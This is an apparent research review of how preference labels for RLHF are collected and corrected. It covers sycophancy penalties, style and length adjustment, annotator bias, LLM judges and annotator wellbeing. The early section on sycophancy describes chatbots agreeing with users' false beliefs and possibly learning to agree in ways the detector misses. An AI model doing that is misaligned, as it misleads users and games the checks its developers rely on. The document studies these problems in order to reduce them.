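$$c = \max\left(0,\ \lambda \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\lambda}$ for agreeing and correcting responses. When agreement has a constant advantage of 0.12, the penalty is also 0.12. In the example with a few very high scores it is about 0.27, although agreeing responses scored lower on average.

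The penalty would only keep the chatbot as sycophantic as it was before training. It also requires software that can detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, which is difficult when the chatbot agrees by leaving something out. The chatbot might learn to agree in ways the software doesn't detect. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, though they cite an earlier study in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

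### Adjusting for length and style

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the length-adjusted scores discussed earlier. They predicted GPT-4's verdicts from the model being evaluated, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length difference to zero.

The adjustment made the ranking harder to manipulate. Before it, asking one version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98, but Chatbot Arena's ranking was not yet adjusted for style. The higher correlation therefore shows that GPT-4's verdicts became more like people's, including any preference people have for long answers.

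In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe Arena's later adjustment of human votes for length, headings, bold text and lists. They measured length differences relative to the total length of the two answers, because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

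In a later analysis that also covered emoji and tone, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because some users ask the chatbot to insult them. A correction that treated hostility as a flaw would penalise models for following those instructions.

Both analyses are observational, as the researchers acknowledge, so tone is hard to separate from content, just as length was. Position on the screen is easier to correct for. If the software assigns positions at random, position is unrelated to quality, so subtracting its effect can't remove real differences in quality. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from a new kind of session favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias in May 2026. These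 votes are stronger evidence of position bias than the small experiments described earlier, although the changelog doesn't give the size of the effect.

Adjustments for style or length can fail in a new setting. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style adjustment by default to its ranking of search-based answers, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that length adjustment needs both long and short answers from every model. If a model writes only long answers, there is little basis for estimating how its short ones would do.

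Developers can make similar corrections to a reward model. The simplest is to subtract a fixed amount for each character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares its own method with a penalty of 0.001 points per character, which lowers the score by half a point for every extra 500 characters. Such a penalty would worsen the error wherever the reward model already scores long answers too low. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found this bias in mathematical reasoning, where ordinary reward models markedly favored shorter responses.

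Another approach is to add training pairs that teach the reward model to ignore style. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes tie training, which uses pairs of equally good responses that differ in style and labels one of each pair "better" at random. A reward model that gave the longer response an extra point would confidently predict the right label for half of these pairs and the wrong one for the rest. Because training penalizes confident mistakes more than it rewards confident correct predictions, the average loss would be 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a model that ignored length. Training therefore pushes the extra point towards zero.

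Random labels weaken the bias but leave the original skewed comparisons in place. *Style-Debiased DPO* instead labels every tie against the favoured style, with a weight chosen to cancel the bias in the other pairs. This can remove more of the bias if the weight is right. Both approaches also need someone to judge whether two responses are equally good, and an annotator who likes long answers may well misjudge this.

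### Giving suspicious labels less influence

Horter and colleagues developed a correction that doesn't require developers to name the favoured feature in advance. An LLM judge reads each prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability $D_f$ that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The rationality parameter for that label is then

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D_f)}}$$

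where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $b$ falls around it. In their larger experiment $\theta$ was 0.40 and $k$ was 30. A label with an estimated bias of 0.3 gets a $b$ of 0.95, and one with an estimate of 0.5 gets 0.05.

The effect on training follows from the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. If $g$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss for one label and its gradient are

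$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-bg}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = -\frac{b}{1 + e^{bg}}$$

The size of the gradient is how hard the label pushes the two scores apart. When the scores are equal, it is $b/2$, so lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the push from 0.5 to 0.05. A lower $b$ also makes the push fade more slowly as the gap grows. At a gap of 4 points, the push is 0.018 for $b = 1$ and 0.040 for $b = 0.1$.

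Lowering $b$ for every label does not help in cases like the puzzle about Linda the bank teller. If three labels favor a biased answer and one favors the correct answer, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.1 increases the biased answer's lead from 1.1 points to 11. The correct answer comes out ahead only if its label has a $b$ more than three times that of the others. The judge must therefore distinguish biased choices from unbiased ones on the same question.

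Horter and colleagues tested this with a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. They turned each question into a choice between the least and most biased answers. In most experiments, they marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four labels. They trained reward models on these labels, then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Before this training, the Mistral model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

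| Biased labels for each correct one | Ordinary training | Training with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle row clearly shows amplification, since labels that were wrong 75% of the time produced a model that was wrong 98% of the time. Other fixed values of $b$ led to the same collapse, as the calculation above predicts, and so did random values. The judge's estimates prevented the collapse, and the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

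However, the labels were simulated. Software marked the biased answers as preferred, and no human rater had been misled by the questions. Every question also had an answer that its creators considered least biased. The 42.4% is a low starting point too, because choosing randomly between two answers would be right half the time.

Success depended heavily on whether the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the correct answer became at least 80 percentage points more common than under ordinary training, but the gain was at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which its verdicts were systematically backwards and then reversing those verdicts.

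An accurate judge did not always produce an accurate model. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the more biased answer 98% of the time, but the trained model chose the correct answer only 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% after ordinary training. With 21 test questions, its improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

The comparisons omit an obvious alternative, discarding the human labels and training on the judge's verdicts. If that worked equally well, the correction would mostly be a way to replace annotators.

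The method is even less certain to work for biases in everyday ratings, because an LLM judge may share them. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the LLM judges favoured flattery although people did not. Such a judge might label an annotator's sensible rejection of flattery as biased. To test this, researchers could collect real ratings of answers with known errors, from people under time pressure and from people with time to check, and see whether the judge could identify the hurried mistakes.

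### Modelling individual annotators

Another way to correct for errors is to estimate how each annotator judges. Horter and colleagues cite earlier methods that give each person a separate value of $b$, so that careful annotators have more influence. Combined with Arena's style adjustment, such a model could look like this:

$$P_j(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b_j\,(r_A - r_B) - \gamma_j\,(s_A - s_B)\right)}$$

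For annotator $j$, $b_j$ measures reliability and $\gamma_j$ measures how strongly a feature such as length affects their choices. Someone who answers at random gets values near zero for both and has almost no influence on the scores. If an annotator always picks the longer response, their $\gamma_j$ is large, which keeps much of that habit from affecting the scores.

This works best for biases that differ between people. If everyone slightly favours long answers, the model can't separate that bias from a real difference in quality using their choices alone. Over many puzzles like the one about Linda, a model that estimated reliability from agreement would give the lowest values of $b_j$ to the minority who reasoned correctly. Removing inconsistent annotators, which Ghafouri and colleagues tried, has a similar weakness if people who share a bias also answer consistently. Including some questions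 with known answers would give the model a better measure of reliability.

Models can also preserve differences of opinion among raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which models that kept annotators' separate perspectives outperformed majority votes on subjective tasks. A developer could predict how several groups would rate a response instead of training on their average rating. But a chatbot still has to give one answer at a time, so someone has to decide which group's preference it should follow.

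### Is correcting people's preferences paternalistic?

Horter and colleagues discuss the main ethical objection to their method. If an annotator picks one response and the developer uses software to infer that they really preferred the other, the developer has overruled them without asking. A company could also call any preference it finds inconvenient a "bias".

They reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people reason less well. Mental shortcuts help people make quick decisions, but a language model doesn't face the same limits on time and attention. Teaching a model these shortcuts could do harm, because users may accept its answers without much question.

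The reply is convincing for the Linda puzzle, where most people would accept the correction once they saw why their answer was impossible. It is much less convincing when a grieving user prefers a long, comforting response to practical advice. No experiment shows which response the user ought to prefer, so giving that choice a low $b$ would replace the annotator's taste with the judge's. Developers could avoid this by showing annotators the suspected mistake and letting them decide whether to change their answer. That would cost more, and some annotators might change an answer only because it was flagged.

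## Which annotation protocols reduce bias and fatigue?

Ratings are hard to correct afterwards because a label rarely shows why someone chose it. An annotation protocol, the full set of rules for a rating task, can prevent some errors and make others easier to find. Some measures follow from simple arithmetic and need little testing, but others are popular mainly because they sound sensible.

### Choosing and training annotators

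Selection is meant to keep out people who are careless or don't know enough for the task. On crowdsourcing sites, researchers often filter workers by how many approved tasks they have completed. According to *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), researchers rarely report the number they require. Three recent papers required 1,000, while guides from outside computer science suggest 100. A high threshold costs researchers nothing, but newcomers may have to do a lot of badly paid work to reach it, such as nearly 17 hours for 1,000 one-minute tasks.

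AI companies can screen candidates directly. *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, describes how about 40 screened contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Ranking collects data efficiently, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. But all 36 depend on one person's mood and mistakes, and in a group of 40, a few people with the same habit can shift the whole dataset.

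Screening raters by how often they agree with the developers' answers also favours people who think like the developers. When Hettiachchi and colleagues had crowdworkers label misogynistic tweets, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts more often than centrists did. Keeping only the workers who agreed most would have unintentionally skewed the group politically.

Training aims to make annotators apply the instructions the same way. In the Setswana project, Abdulmumin and colleagues gave their three annotators two practice rounds and written guidelines with six worked examples for each label. Agreement still fell by about a third over the seven batches. The training may have helped at first, but there was no untrained group for comparison.

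Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having annotators relabel a small fixed set of practice items at the start of every batch. Twenty items before each batch of 500 would add 4% to the work. But annotators who see the same 20 items each time may remember their old answers and appear more consistent than they are. Drawing different items each time from a larger set with agreed labels would avoid this.

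### Criteria and scores

Annotators who interpret "helpful" differently will disagree even if they want the same things from a chatbot. A more precise instruction might define a helpful response as one the user could act on without asking another question, then give examples of close cases. Writing good examples takes time, and long guidelines are tiring to keep in mind.

Changing a task's design can make people stricter without making them more accurate. Duan, Ho and Yin studied crowdworkers who judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The task's design significantly affected how strict the judgements were, but there was little evidence that it affected their quality. A developer who sees more "harmful" labels after rewriting the guidelines therefore can't assume that the new labels are better.

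Those who write the instructions also have to decide what to tell annotators about the purpose of the work. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training a system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they thought it should have. For example, someone who prefers a blunt answer might choose the polite one because they think a chatbot ought to be polite.

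Another measure is to ask raters for a separate score on each criterion. Lambert notes that a single label reduces the many dimensions of a preference to one number. *Helpful or Safe?* used three reward models to re-score 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose labels came from a language model. Two general-purpose models scored the dataset's preferred response higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but the third, trained on safety data, did so in only 45.2%. That is significantly below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Separate scores would have let developers choose that trade-off.

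Separate scores don't remove halo effects if one person gives them all at once. Hosking and colleagues used different people for overall scores and error checks, which lowers this risk but costs more. If each of four criteria has its own group of raters, a project pays for every response to be read four times. Scoring also worked much worse than pairwise comparison for the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, so it may be better to ask raters which response is more accurate, and then which is safer, than to ask for scores out of five.

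### Names and positions

Annotators who know which model wrote a response may let the model's reputation affect their rating. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's beliefs about an AI system's capabilities affect which of its actions they prefer. For instance, an annotator who thinks one model is bad at arithmetic might check its sums but trust another model's.

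Hiding the models' names takes almost no effort, and Arena does it until after the vote. It works less well when models have recognisable habits, because a rater who has read thousands of responses may guess which model wrote one. Project staff can remove obvious clues, such as a model introducing itself, but standardising the style would remove part of what raters are supposed to judge.

Randomising which response comes first is just as cheap. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A when position has no effect. Appearing first adds 8 percentage points to its share, and appearing second takes 8 away. If A always comes first, it gets 68% of the votes, and if it always comes second, it gets 52%. Showing each order to half of the annotators gives

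$$\frac{68\% + 52\%}{2} = 60\%$$

Presentation order still skews each label. An annotator who picked A because it came first leaves the same record as one who picked it for its content, and many datasets have only a few labels for each pair. With three annotators, two must see the same order, so A's expected share of the labels is either 62.7% or 57.3%. Across thousands of pairs, these errors largely cancel out because the better response comes first about as often as second. The reward model gets noisier labels but doesn't learn to favour any kind of response. If the software always put the newer model's response first, the same 8-point effect would systematically favour that model.

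Averaging the results from both orders gives the true preference rate only when a response gains as much from coming first as it loses from coming second. A response that 95% of people prefer can lose 8 percentage points but can't gain 8. If position adds to the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, averaging pulls the result towards 50%. This hardly matters for small effects. But if coming first adds 2 to the score difference, a true 60% becomes 92% in one order and 17% in the other. The average is 54%, so the preferred response still wins, but by a smaller margin.

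Having the same person judge each pair in both orders, as Koo and colleagues did, shows which verdicts depend on position. This doubles the number of judgements, so a project might do it for a sample of pairs and randomise the order within the rest. Shuffling the sequence of pairs separately for each annotator also helps, because otherwise everyone reaches the same pairs when they are tired.

### Permission to have no preference

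Forcing a choice creates labels for preferences that annotators don't have. Suppose 50 of 100 annotators prefer response A, 20 prefer B and 30 have no opinion. Those with an opinion favour A by 71% to 29%. If the other 30 must choose and pick at random, A's share falls to about 65%. If they all pick the longer response, and that is B, the vote is tied at 50 each.

Offering an "I don't know" option can change survey results dramatically, so a similar option for annotators would probably change preference data too, though the remaining labels wouldn't necessarily be better. A tired annotator can use it to skip difficult comparisons, which are often the ones developers most want judged. Tracking how often each person uses the option and asking for a short reason would make it less attractive as a shortcut.

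"Equally good" and "can't tell" should be separate options because they mean different things for training. The usual training formula can count a tie as half a vote for each response, which pulls their scores together and makes sense for two equally good poems. But an annotator who can't follow either of two proofs gives no information about their quality, so that label should be left out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered "can't tell" in their experiments and excluded those answers.

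### Checks and repeats

An attention check is an item that any careful person should get right, such as a choice between a sensible response and an off-topic one. Suppose a careful annotator fails 3% of these checks and a careless one guesses.

| Rule | Careful annotators who pass | Guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 checks, no mistakes allowed | 86% | 3% |
| 5 checks, one mistake allowed | 99% | 19% |
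| 10 checks, one mistake allowed | 97% | 1% |

Ten checks in a batch of 200 comparisons add 5% to the work and separate the two groups well. They should be spread across the session, because someone who is alert at the start may not be three hours later.

Passing comprehension checks doesn't mean that an annotator is unbiased. Schroeder and colleagues found that people who saw suggested tags labelled text differently from people who didn't, although both groups failed about as many checks. An annotator can notice that a response is off topic and still believe a false claim that is stated confidently.

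Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four kinds of test for annotators' verdicts. Repeating an item in a later session tests whether a verdict is stable and can reveal non-attitudes. Rewording an item can reveal preferences that people construct on the spot. Randomising the presentation helps to detect satisficing, and using several items for each criterion helps to detect annotators who interpret the criterion differently.

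They also recommend that developers use the test results to drop or downweight non-attitudes, interpret constructed preferences cautiously, fix questions that people misread, and keep stable disagreements in the data. This is more careful than the common practice of discarding whatever annotators disagree about, but sorting real labels into these groups takes judgement, as the unstable scores for "Hi there!" showed.

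Repeated comparisons are better for assessing a dataset than for assessing one annotator. If an annotator repeats 40 comparisons and normally gives the same answer 68% of the time, the measured rate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. That is too imprecise to justify dismissing anyone for scoring 60%. Fifty such annotators provide 2,000 repeats, which reduces the typical error to about 1 point.

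### Breaks and timing

Session limits should reduce tiredness, but there is no good evidence for how many hours raters can work before their preference judgements get worse. A ten-minute paid break in every hour raises the cost of each label by 20% if raters otherwise work at the same speed. A company could randomly assign raters to different break schedules to test whether the breaks prevent enough bad labels to justify that cost.

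Software could instead suggest a break when someone shows signs of fatigue. Abdulmumin and colleagues propose an alert when an annotator's average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. That threshold could cause false alarms even in their own project, where an attentive annotator who often chose "neutral" could average 1.85. In pairwise comparisons with random positions, someone who chooses the left response half the time averages

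$$\frac{1}{1 - (0.5^2 + 0.5^2)} = 2$$

so the alert would go off for nearly every careful annotator. Comparing each person's runs with the length expected from their own mix of labels would be a fairer test.

The same researchers' main recommendation is to have everyone label a batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or even in a shared online session. They base this on the Setswana annotators' higher agreement on tweets they labelled at about the same time, but that agreement may have had other causes. Higher agreement also wouldn't necessarily mean better labels, since people who all work late on a Friday may agree because they are tired and make the same mistakes.

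Annotators can easily label 500 tweets within a 48-hour window, because at 9 seconds each they take 75 minutes. If each comparison takes five minutes, 500 of them take almost 42 hours, so batches would have to be much smaller. Deadlines can also push people into longer sessions, which would undo some of the benefit. A project could test the idea by randomly giving some batches a two-day window and others three weeks, then comparing annotators' agreement and their accuracy on items with known answers.

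### Reminders, and predicting other people's answers

Some researchers have tried to change how annotators think about the task. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju asked crowdworkers for their opinions on a topic and compared these with their labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019) describes a later experiment by the same researchers, in which crowdworkers labeled statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. They were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it.

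Hube and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions. One reminded workers of their own biases before they answered. The other, called social projection, asked them to choose the label they thought most other workers would choose. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, describe both as ways to reduce bias in crowdsourcing, and note that social projection worked with people but failed on language models.

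Both changes add one or two sentences, but social projection suits some tasks much better than others. Whether a statement is opinionated has a reasonably objective answer, and thinking about other readers may help people set their own views aside. But a preference judgement is supposed to record the annotator's own view. Suppose 60% of people want a secular response to grief and 40% want a religious one. If everyone correctly predicts the majority's choice, all the labels favour the secular response and the data contain no record of the minority's preference. Social projection also wouldn't help with a bias that people share, since someone who likes long answers will probably expect others to like them too.

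A reminder leaves the judgement to the annotator, but it could cause overcorrection. An annotator who has just read a warning about long answers may reject one even when it is the better response. A test on preference judgements should therefore include some pairs in which the longer response is known to be better and some in which it is known to be worse.

### Training people to fit the algorithm

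Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people behave more like the algorithm's model of them, instead of improving the model. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle crossing a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1, and reaching the destination added 50. If the vehicle starts five moves from its destination, its best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45.

| | Clip A: three moves towards the destination | Clip B: three moves away, collecting a coin |
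|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip | −3 | −2 |
| Moves left to the destination | 2 | 8 |
| Best total still possible | 45 | 40 |

Most RLHF algorithms for such tasks assume that people compare the points earned during each clip, known as the partial return. Clip B is 1 point ahead, so with $b = 1$ the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will choose it. An alternative model assumes that people compare regret, which is how much each clip loses relative to the best possible play. Clip A has a regret of 0 and clip B has a regret of 5, so fewer than 1% would choose B. If people compare regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will learn the wrong values even when their choices are sensible.

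Participants first learned the point values, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to value. Some groups then saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, while others practised calculating one of the two. For other groups, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

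| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| New question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Fatigue may have caused the failure in the third row. People who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble focusing than people who learned the simpler partial return. But the untrained group already made choices close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, a new question shifted people's choices significantly towards a model it wasn't designed for.

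The small groups make these results less certain than they look. The statistical tests compare individual choices, and ten people making 50 choices each produce 500 choices. If the correlation between any two choices by the same person is 0.1, which is a guess, those 500 contain about as much information as 85 independent ones.

Matching the model also didn't guarantee that the algorithm learned the right values. In the original game, training people to use partial return led to worse learning than no training, although the paper's conclusion describes every form of training as successful. The researchers attribute the poor result to choices that don't contain enough information to work out the points.

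This method offers little for single chatbot responses, because the two models hardly differ when there is only one step to judge. It could matter for AI agents that carry out long tasks. If an agent deletes a folder without checking it and the folder happens to be empty, an annotator who looks at outcomes would see no problem, while one who looks at decisions would mark the agent down. Before writing the question, developers should decide whether they want annotators to judge outcomes or decisions.

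### Whose judgement is it?

One objection to this kind of training is that it replaces the annotator's view with the designer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. That is convincing in their game, where everyone learned the same scoring system and the researchers could check the result. It is harder to defend for text, because nobody has a scoring system for answers to a grieving user. Telling annotators to judge only how practical an answer is could change what they value in it as well as how they express it.

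Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, and the objection to training them is stronger for some roles than others. Annotators may extend the developer's judgement by applying its rules to more cases than its staff could read. Training them to follow those rules is no more objectionable than teaching a newspaper's editors its house style. Annotators may also provide evidence, as doctors do when they judge whether medical advice is accurate. Developers can train these annotators to check answers better, but shouldn't teach them which answers to approve.

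In the third role, annotators have their own authority, for example as representatives of the public. If a company asks the public how a chatbot should discuss religion but then trains people until they give the answers it expected, it doesn't learn what the public thinks. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into dimensions, each with a suitable process. An annotator could then follow the company's rules on formatting but give their own view on tone.

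### Replacing people with LLM judges

LLM judges don't get tired or bored, and running every comparison in both orders costs little, but they have their own biases. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey tested models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both from 2025. Across eight models, the judges picked the second response about 61% of the time. Replacing labels such as "Response A" and "Response B" with neutral codes reduced this bias by 4 to 7 percentage points.

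Scores also depended on the format. When judges rated how sexist a text was, the average was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 but 3.17 on an equivalent letter scale. Padolsey suggests that models associate high numbers with good qualities, so they are less likely to give a high number for something bad. Clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when the judge considered clarity last.

Telling a judge to avoid a bias can strengthen it. In one format, an instruction to avoid position bias increased Padolsey's judges' preference for the second response by over 5 points. Sumita and colleagues had better results when they adapted Hube and colleagues' two techniques for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test for bias, they told the judge that most people preferred one response, then repeated the comparison with the claim reversed. GPT-3.5 followed the claim both times in 52% of pairs. A reminder about the bias reduced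 this to 26%, about the rate for random choices.

The reminder did little to reduce GPT-3.5's other biases, however. The effect of order barely changed, and the model chose the longer response slightly more often, at 62% instead of 60%. When GPT-3.5 was asked to answer as most people would, its rate of following the false claim rose to 96%. This is unsurprising because the claim was about what most people thought.

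Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Padolsey warns that a panel of models with the same position bias will reproduce it, and may make the biased result look more certain. In *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015) warned that the majority of human judges can also be wrong, even in a large group, when the task itself leads people into error.

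Newer models are generally better judges, but they aren't equally good at every task. In 2026, Abdulmumin and colleagues gave GPT-5 six examples and asked it to label Setswana tweets as positive, negative or neutral. It matched the annotators' majority label 62.5% of the time, compared with about 43% for always answering "neutral". Some of the mismatches may have been the annotators' mistakes, since their agreement with each other had declined, but a project in a less common language would be unwise to rely on the model alone.

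Using people and LLM judges together could work better than using either alone, because their biases differ. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, LLM judges favoured flattery and people didn't. A project could have an LLM judge compare every pair in both orders, then send people the pairs on which its verdict changed, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because a judge that always favours flattery will give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

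### What developers disclose

Survey researchers have used many of these measures for decades. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a chatbot may say. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards. Developers often don't establish whether their questions measure what they are meant to (construct validity) or define whose views the annotators represent. There are also problems in how developers combine and interpret the answers.

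Developers select the annotators, give them instructions that define "good" behaviour in advance, and then filter out or average away much of the remaining disagreement. The result can look like a measure of what people want even though it largely reflects the developer's own rules.

A developer that hires lawyers to check legal advice could reply that it needs competent lawyers, not a representative sample of the public. That answers the complaint about whose views the annotators represent, but not the one about construct validity, since expert ratings can also measure the wrong thing.

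D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards (documents describing a model's behaviour and safety tests) and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a deployed system reflects. Publishing the instructions, the selection rules and the share of discarded labels would help, and companies could do this without identifying any annotator. Abdulmumin and colleagues add that agreement should be reported for each batch, because their overall figure didn't show that agreement had declined. The evidence for most individual measures is still thin, and such records would also allow comparison of protocols across companies.

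| Measure | Target | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting annotators | Carelessness, lack of knowledge | Weak for bias; can favour people who share the developer's views |
| Training and worked examples | Different readings of the instructions | Weak; did not prevent a decline in one small project |
| Precise criteria | Different readings of the instructions | Mixed; task design can change strictness without improving quality |
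| Separate scores | Halo effects, hidden trade-offs | Good evidence of the problem, less for the remedy |
| Hidden model names | Reputation | Indirect, but almost free |
| Random or swapped order | Position bias | Strong for averages, because the balance follows from the design; single labels stay skewed |
| "No preference" option | Non-attitudes | Moderate, mostly from opinion surveys |
| Attention checks | Carelessness | Moderate for carelessness, poor for bias |
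| Repeated items | Non-attitudes, drift | Good for finding unstable ratings; does not fix them |
| Session limits and breaks | Tiredness | Weak for preference judgements |
| Labelling an item at about the same time | Drift | Weak; one observational study of three annotators |
| Reminders and social projection | Annotators' own opinions | Limited; tested on labelling statements, not on preferences |
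| Training people to fit the algorithm | Mismatch between people and the algorithm | Moderate in simple games, untested on text in these experiments |
| LLM judges | Fatigue, cost | Strong evidence that they have biases of their own |

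## Which measures protect annotators from distress, and do they work?

Projects that ask people to read abusive or violent text usually take steps to protect them, such as limiting how much each person reads, letting people refuse some of it, or helping them cope afterwards. Most projects adopt these measures because they sound sensible, and few test them. Experiments on such measures have often had disappointing results, although most used images or participants who weren't annotators.

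### What projects have tried

Before Anthropic's red-teaming project, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had worked to protect workers from harmful content at large technology companies. Following their advice, the researchers wrote instructions that warned attackers what they might see and told them to choose topics within their own "risk tolerance". The researchers also suggested taking walks, setting time limits and alternating with milder tasks.

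The reviewers who read other people's attacks got more protection. They could preview each conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. They earned an hourly wage because the interviewees had warned that quotas add to the stress. Most attackers instead earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some reused a single template, such as asking for an insult that starts with a particular letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to finish more tasks, so paying by the task can harm the data as well as the annotators.

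For the chatbot Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues at first strictly limited how many examples of each harm they collected and how often any annotator could see certain harms. They raised a limit only if annotators didn't report that the work was affecting them. Annotators could skip a task or a rule at any time without penalty. Some annotators who were asked to attack the chatbot wrote that their messages didn't reflect their beliefs, so the researchers added a statement to the instructions that they understood this. The change took little effort and may have eased some people's guilt.

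*HarmPot* (2024) describes a project in which annotators judged whether social media posts in Hindi and English could lead to violence in India. No annotator could read more than 200 texts a week. The researchers arranged counselling and held a compulsory weekly meeting for "venting out". They avoided crowdworkers and outside contractors to make sure these protections were in place.

| | Ganguli and colleagues | Glaese and colleagues | *HarmPot* |
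|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposure | Suggested breaks and time limits | Limits for each harm, with other rules mixed in | 200 texts a week |
| More control | Warnings, choice of topic, previews for reviewers | Skipping without penalty | None reported |
| Support | Chat channel for reviewers | Comment box | Counselling, weekly meeting |
| Check on wellbeing | Occasional survey of reviewers | Survey after each task on a harm rule | None reported |

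None of these projects compared its annotators with a group that lacked the protections, so the low distress in the first two projects' surveys doesn't show that the protections worked.

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) recommends that research teams explain the risks before work starts, check in regularly, limit exposure, provide psychological support and hold a debriefing at the end. It also recommends giving annotators both anonymous and individual ways to raise problems. The researchers concede that an average laboratory may not be able to afford in-house counselling, but say it should then at least direct people to university or public services. They also acknowledge that, as well-resourced academics, they can't claim to have centred their advice on the views of underpaid annotators.

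In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) recommends similar measures, including daily limits and spreading difficult tasks across a team. These recommendations are a judgement based on twenty years of building Arabic datasets, and the paper reports no test of whether the measures work.

### How much should one person read?

*HarmPot*'s weekly limit is strict by commercial standards. Sama's workers in Kenya would have reached it within two days at the pace they described, or on the third day at the lower pace the company gave.

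However, limiting the number of texts controls exposure only crudely. Many of the *HarmPot* texts were short posts, and some had no potential to cause violence, while some of Sama's passages described abuse in over 1,000 words. A better limit would count a long description of torture as more than a one-line insult. Annotators could help decide how much each kind of text should count by rating how upsetting they find a small sample.

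Limits also make a project slower or require more people. Three annotators read each of the roughly 2,000 posts in *HarmPot*'s main dataset, for a total of about 6,000 readings. At 200 posts a week each, three annotators would need ten weeks. A company that needed the labels in one week would need 30 annotators.

Whether it's better to spread the work among more people depends on how the risk of harm grows with exposure. Suppose a project needs 60,000 readings, and anyone who does 6,000 of them has a 20% chance of developing symptoms of trauma. The table shows how many people would develop symptoms with 10 annotators and with 100.

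| How the risk grows | 10 people, 6,000 readings each | 100 people, 600 readings each |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of readings | 2 | 2 |
| With the square of that number | 2 | 0.2 |
| With its square root | 2 | About 6 |

The second row could be realistic if people recover well from small amounts of exposure, and the third if a few texts are enough to harm some vulnerable people. The studies that link moderators' daily exposure to distress don't show which pattern is right, so a developer can't use them to decide where to set the limit.

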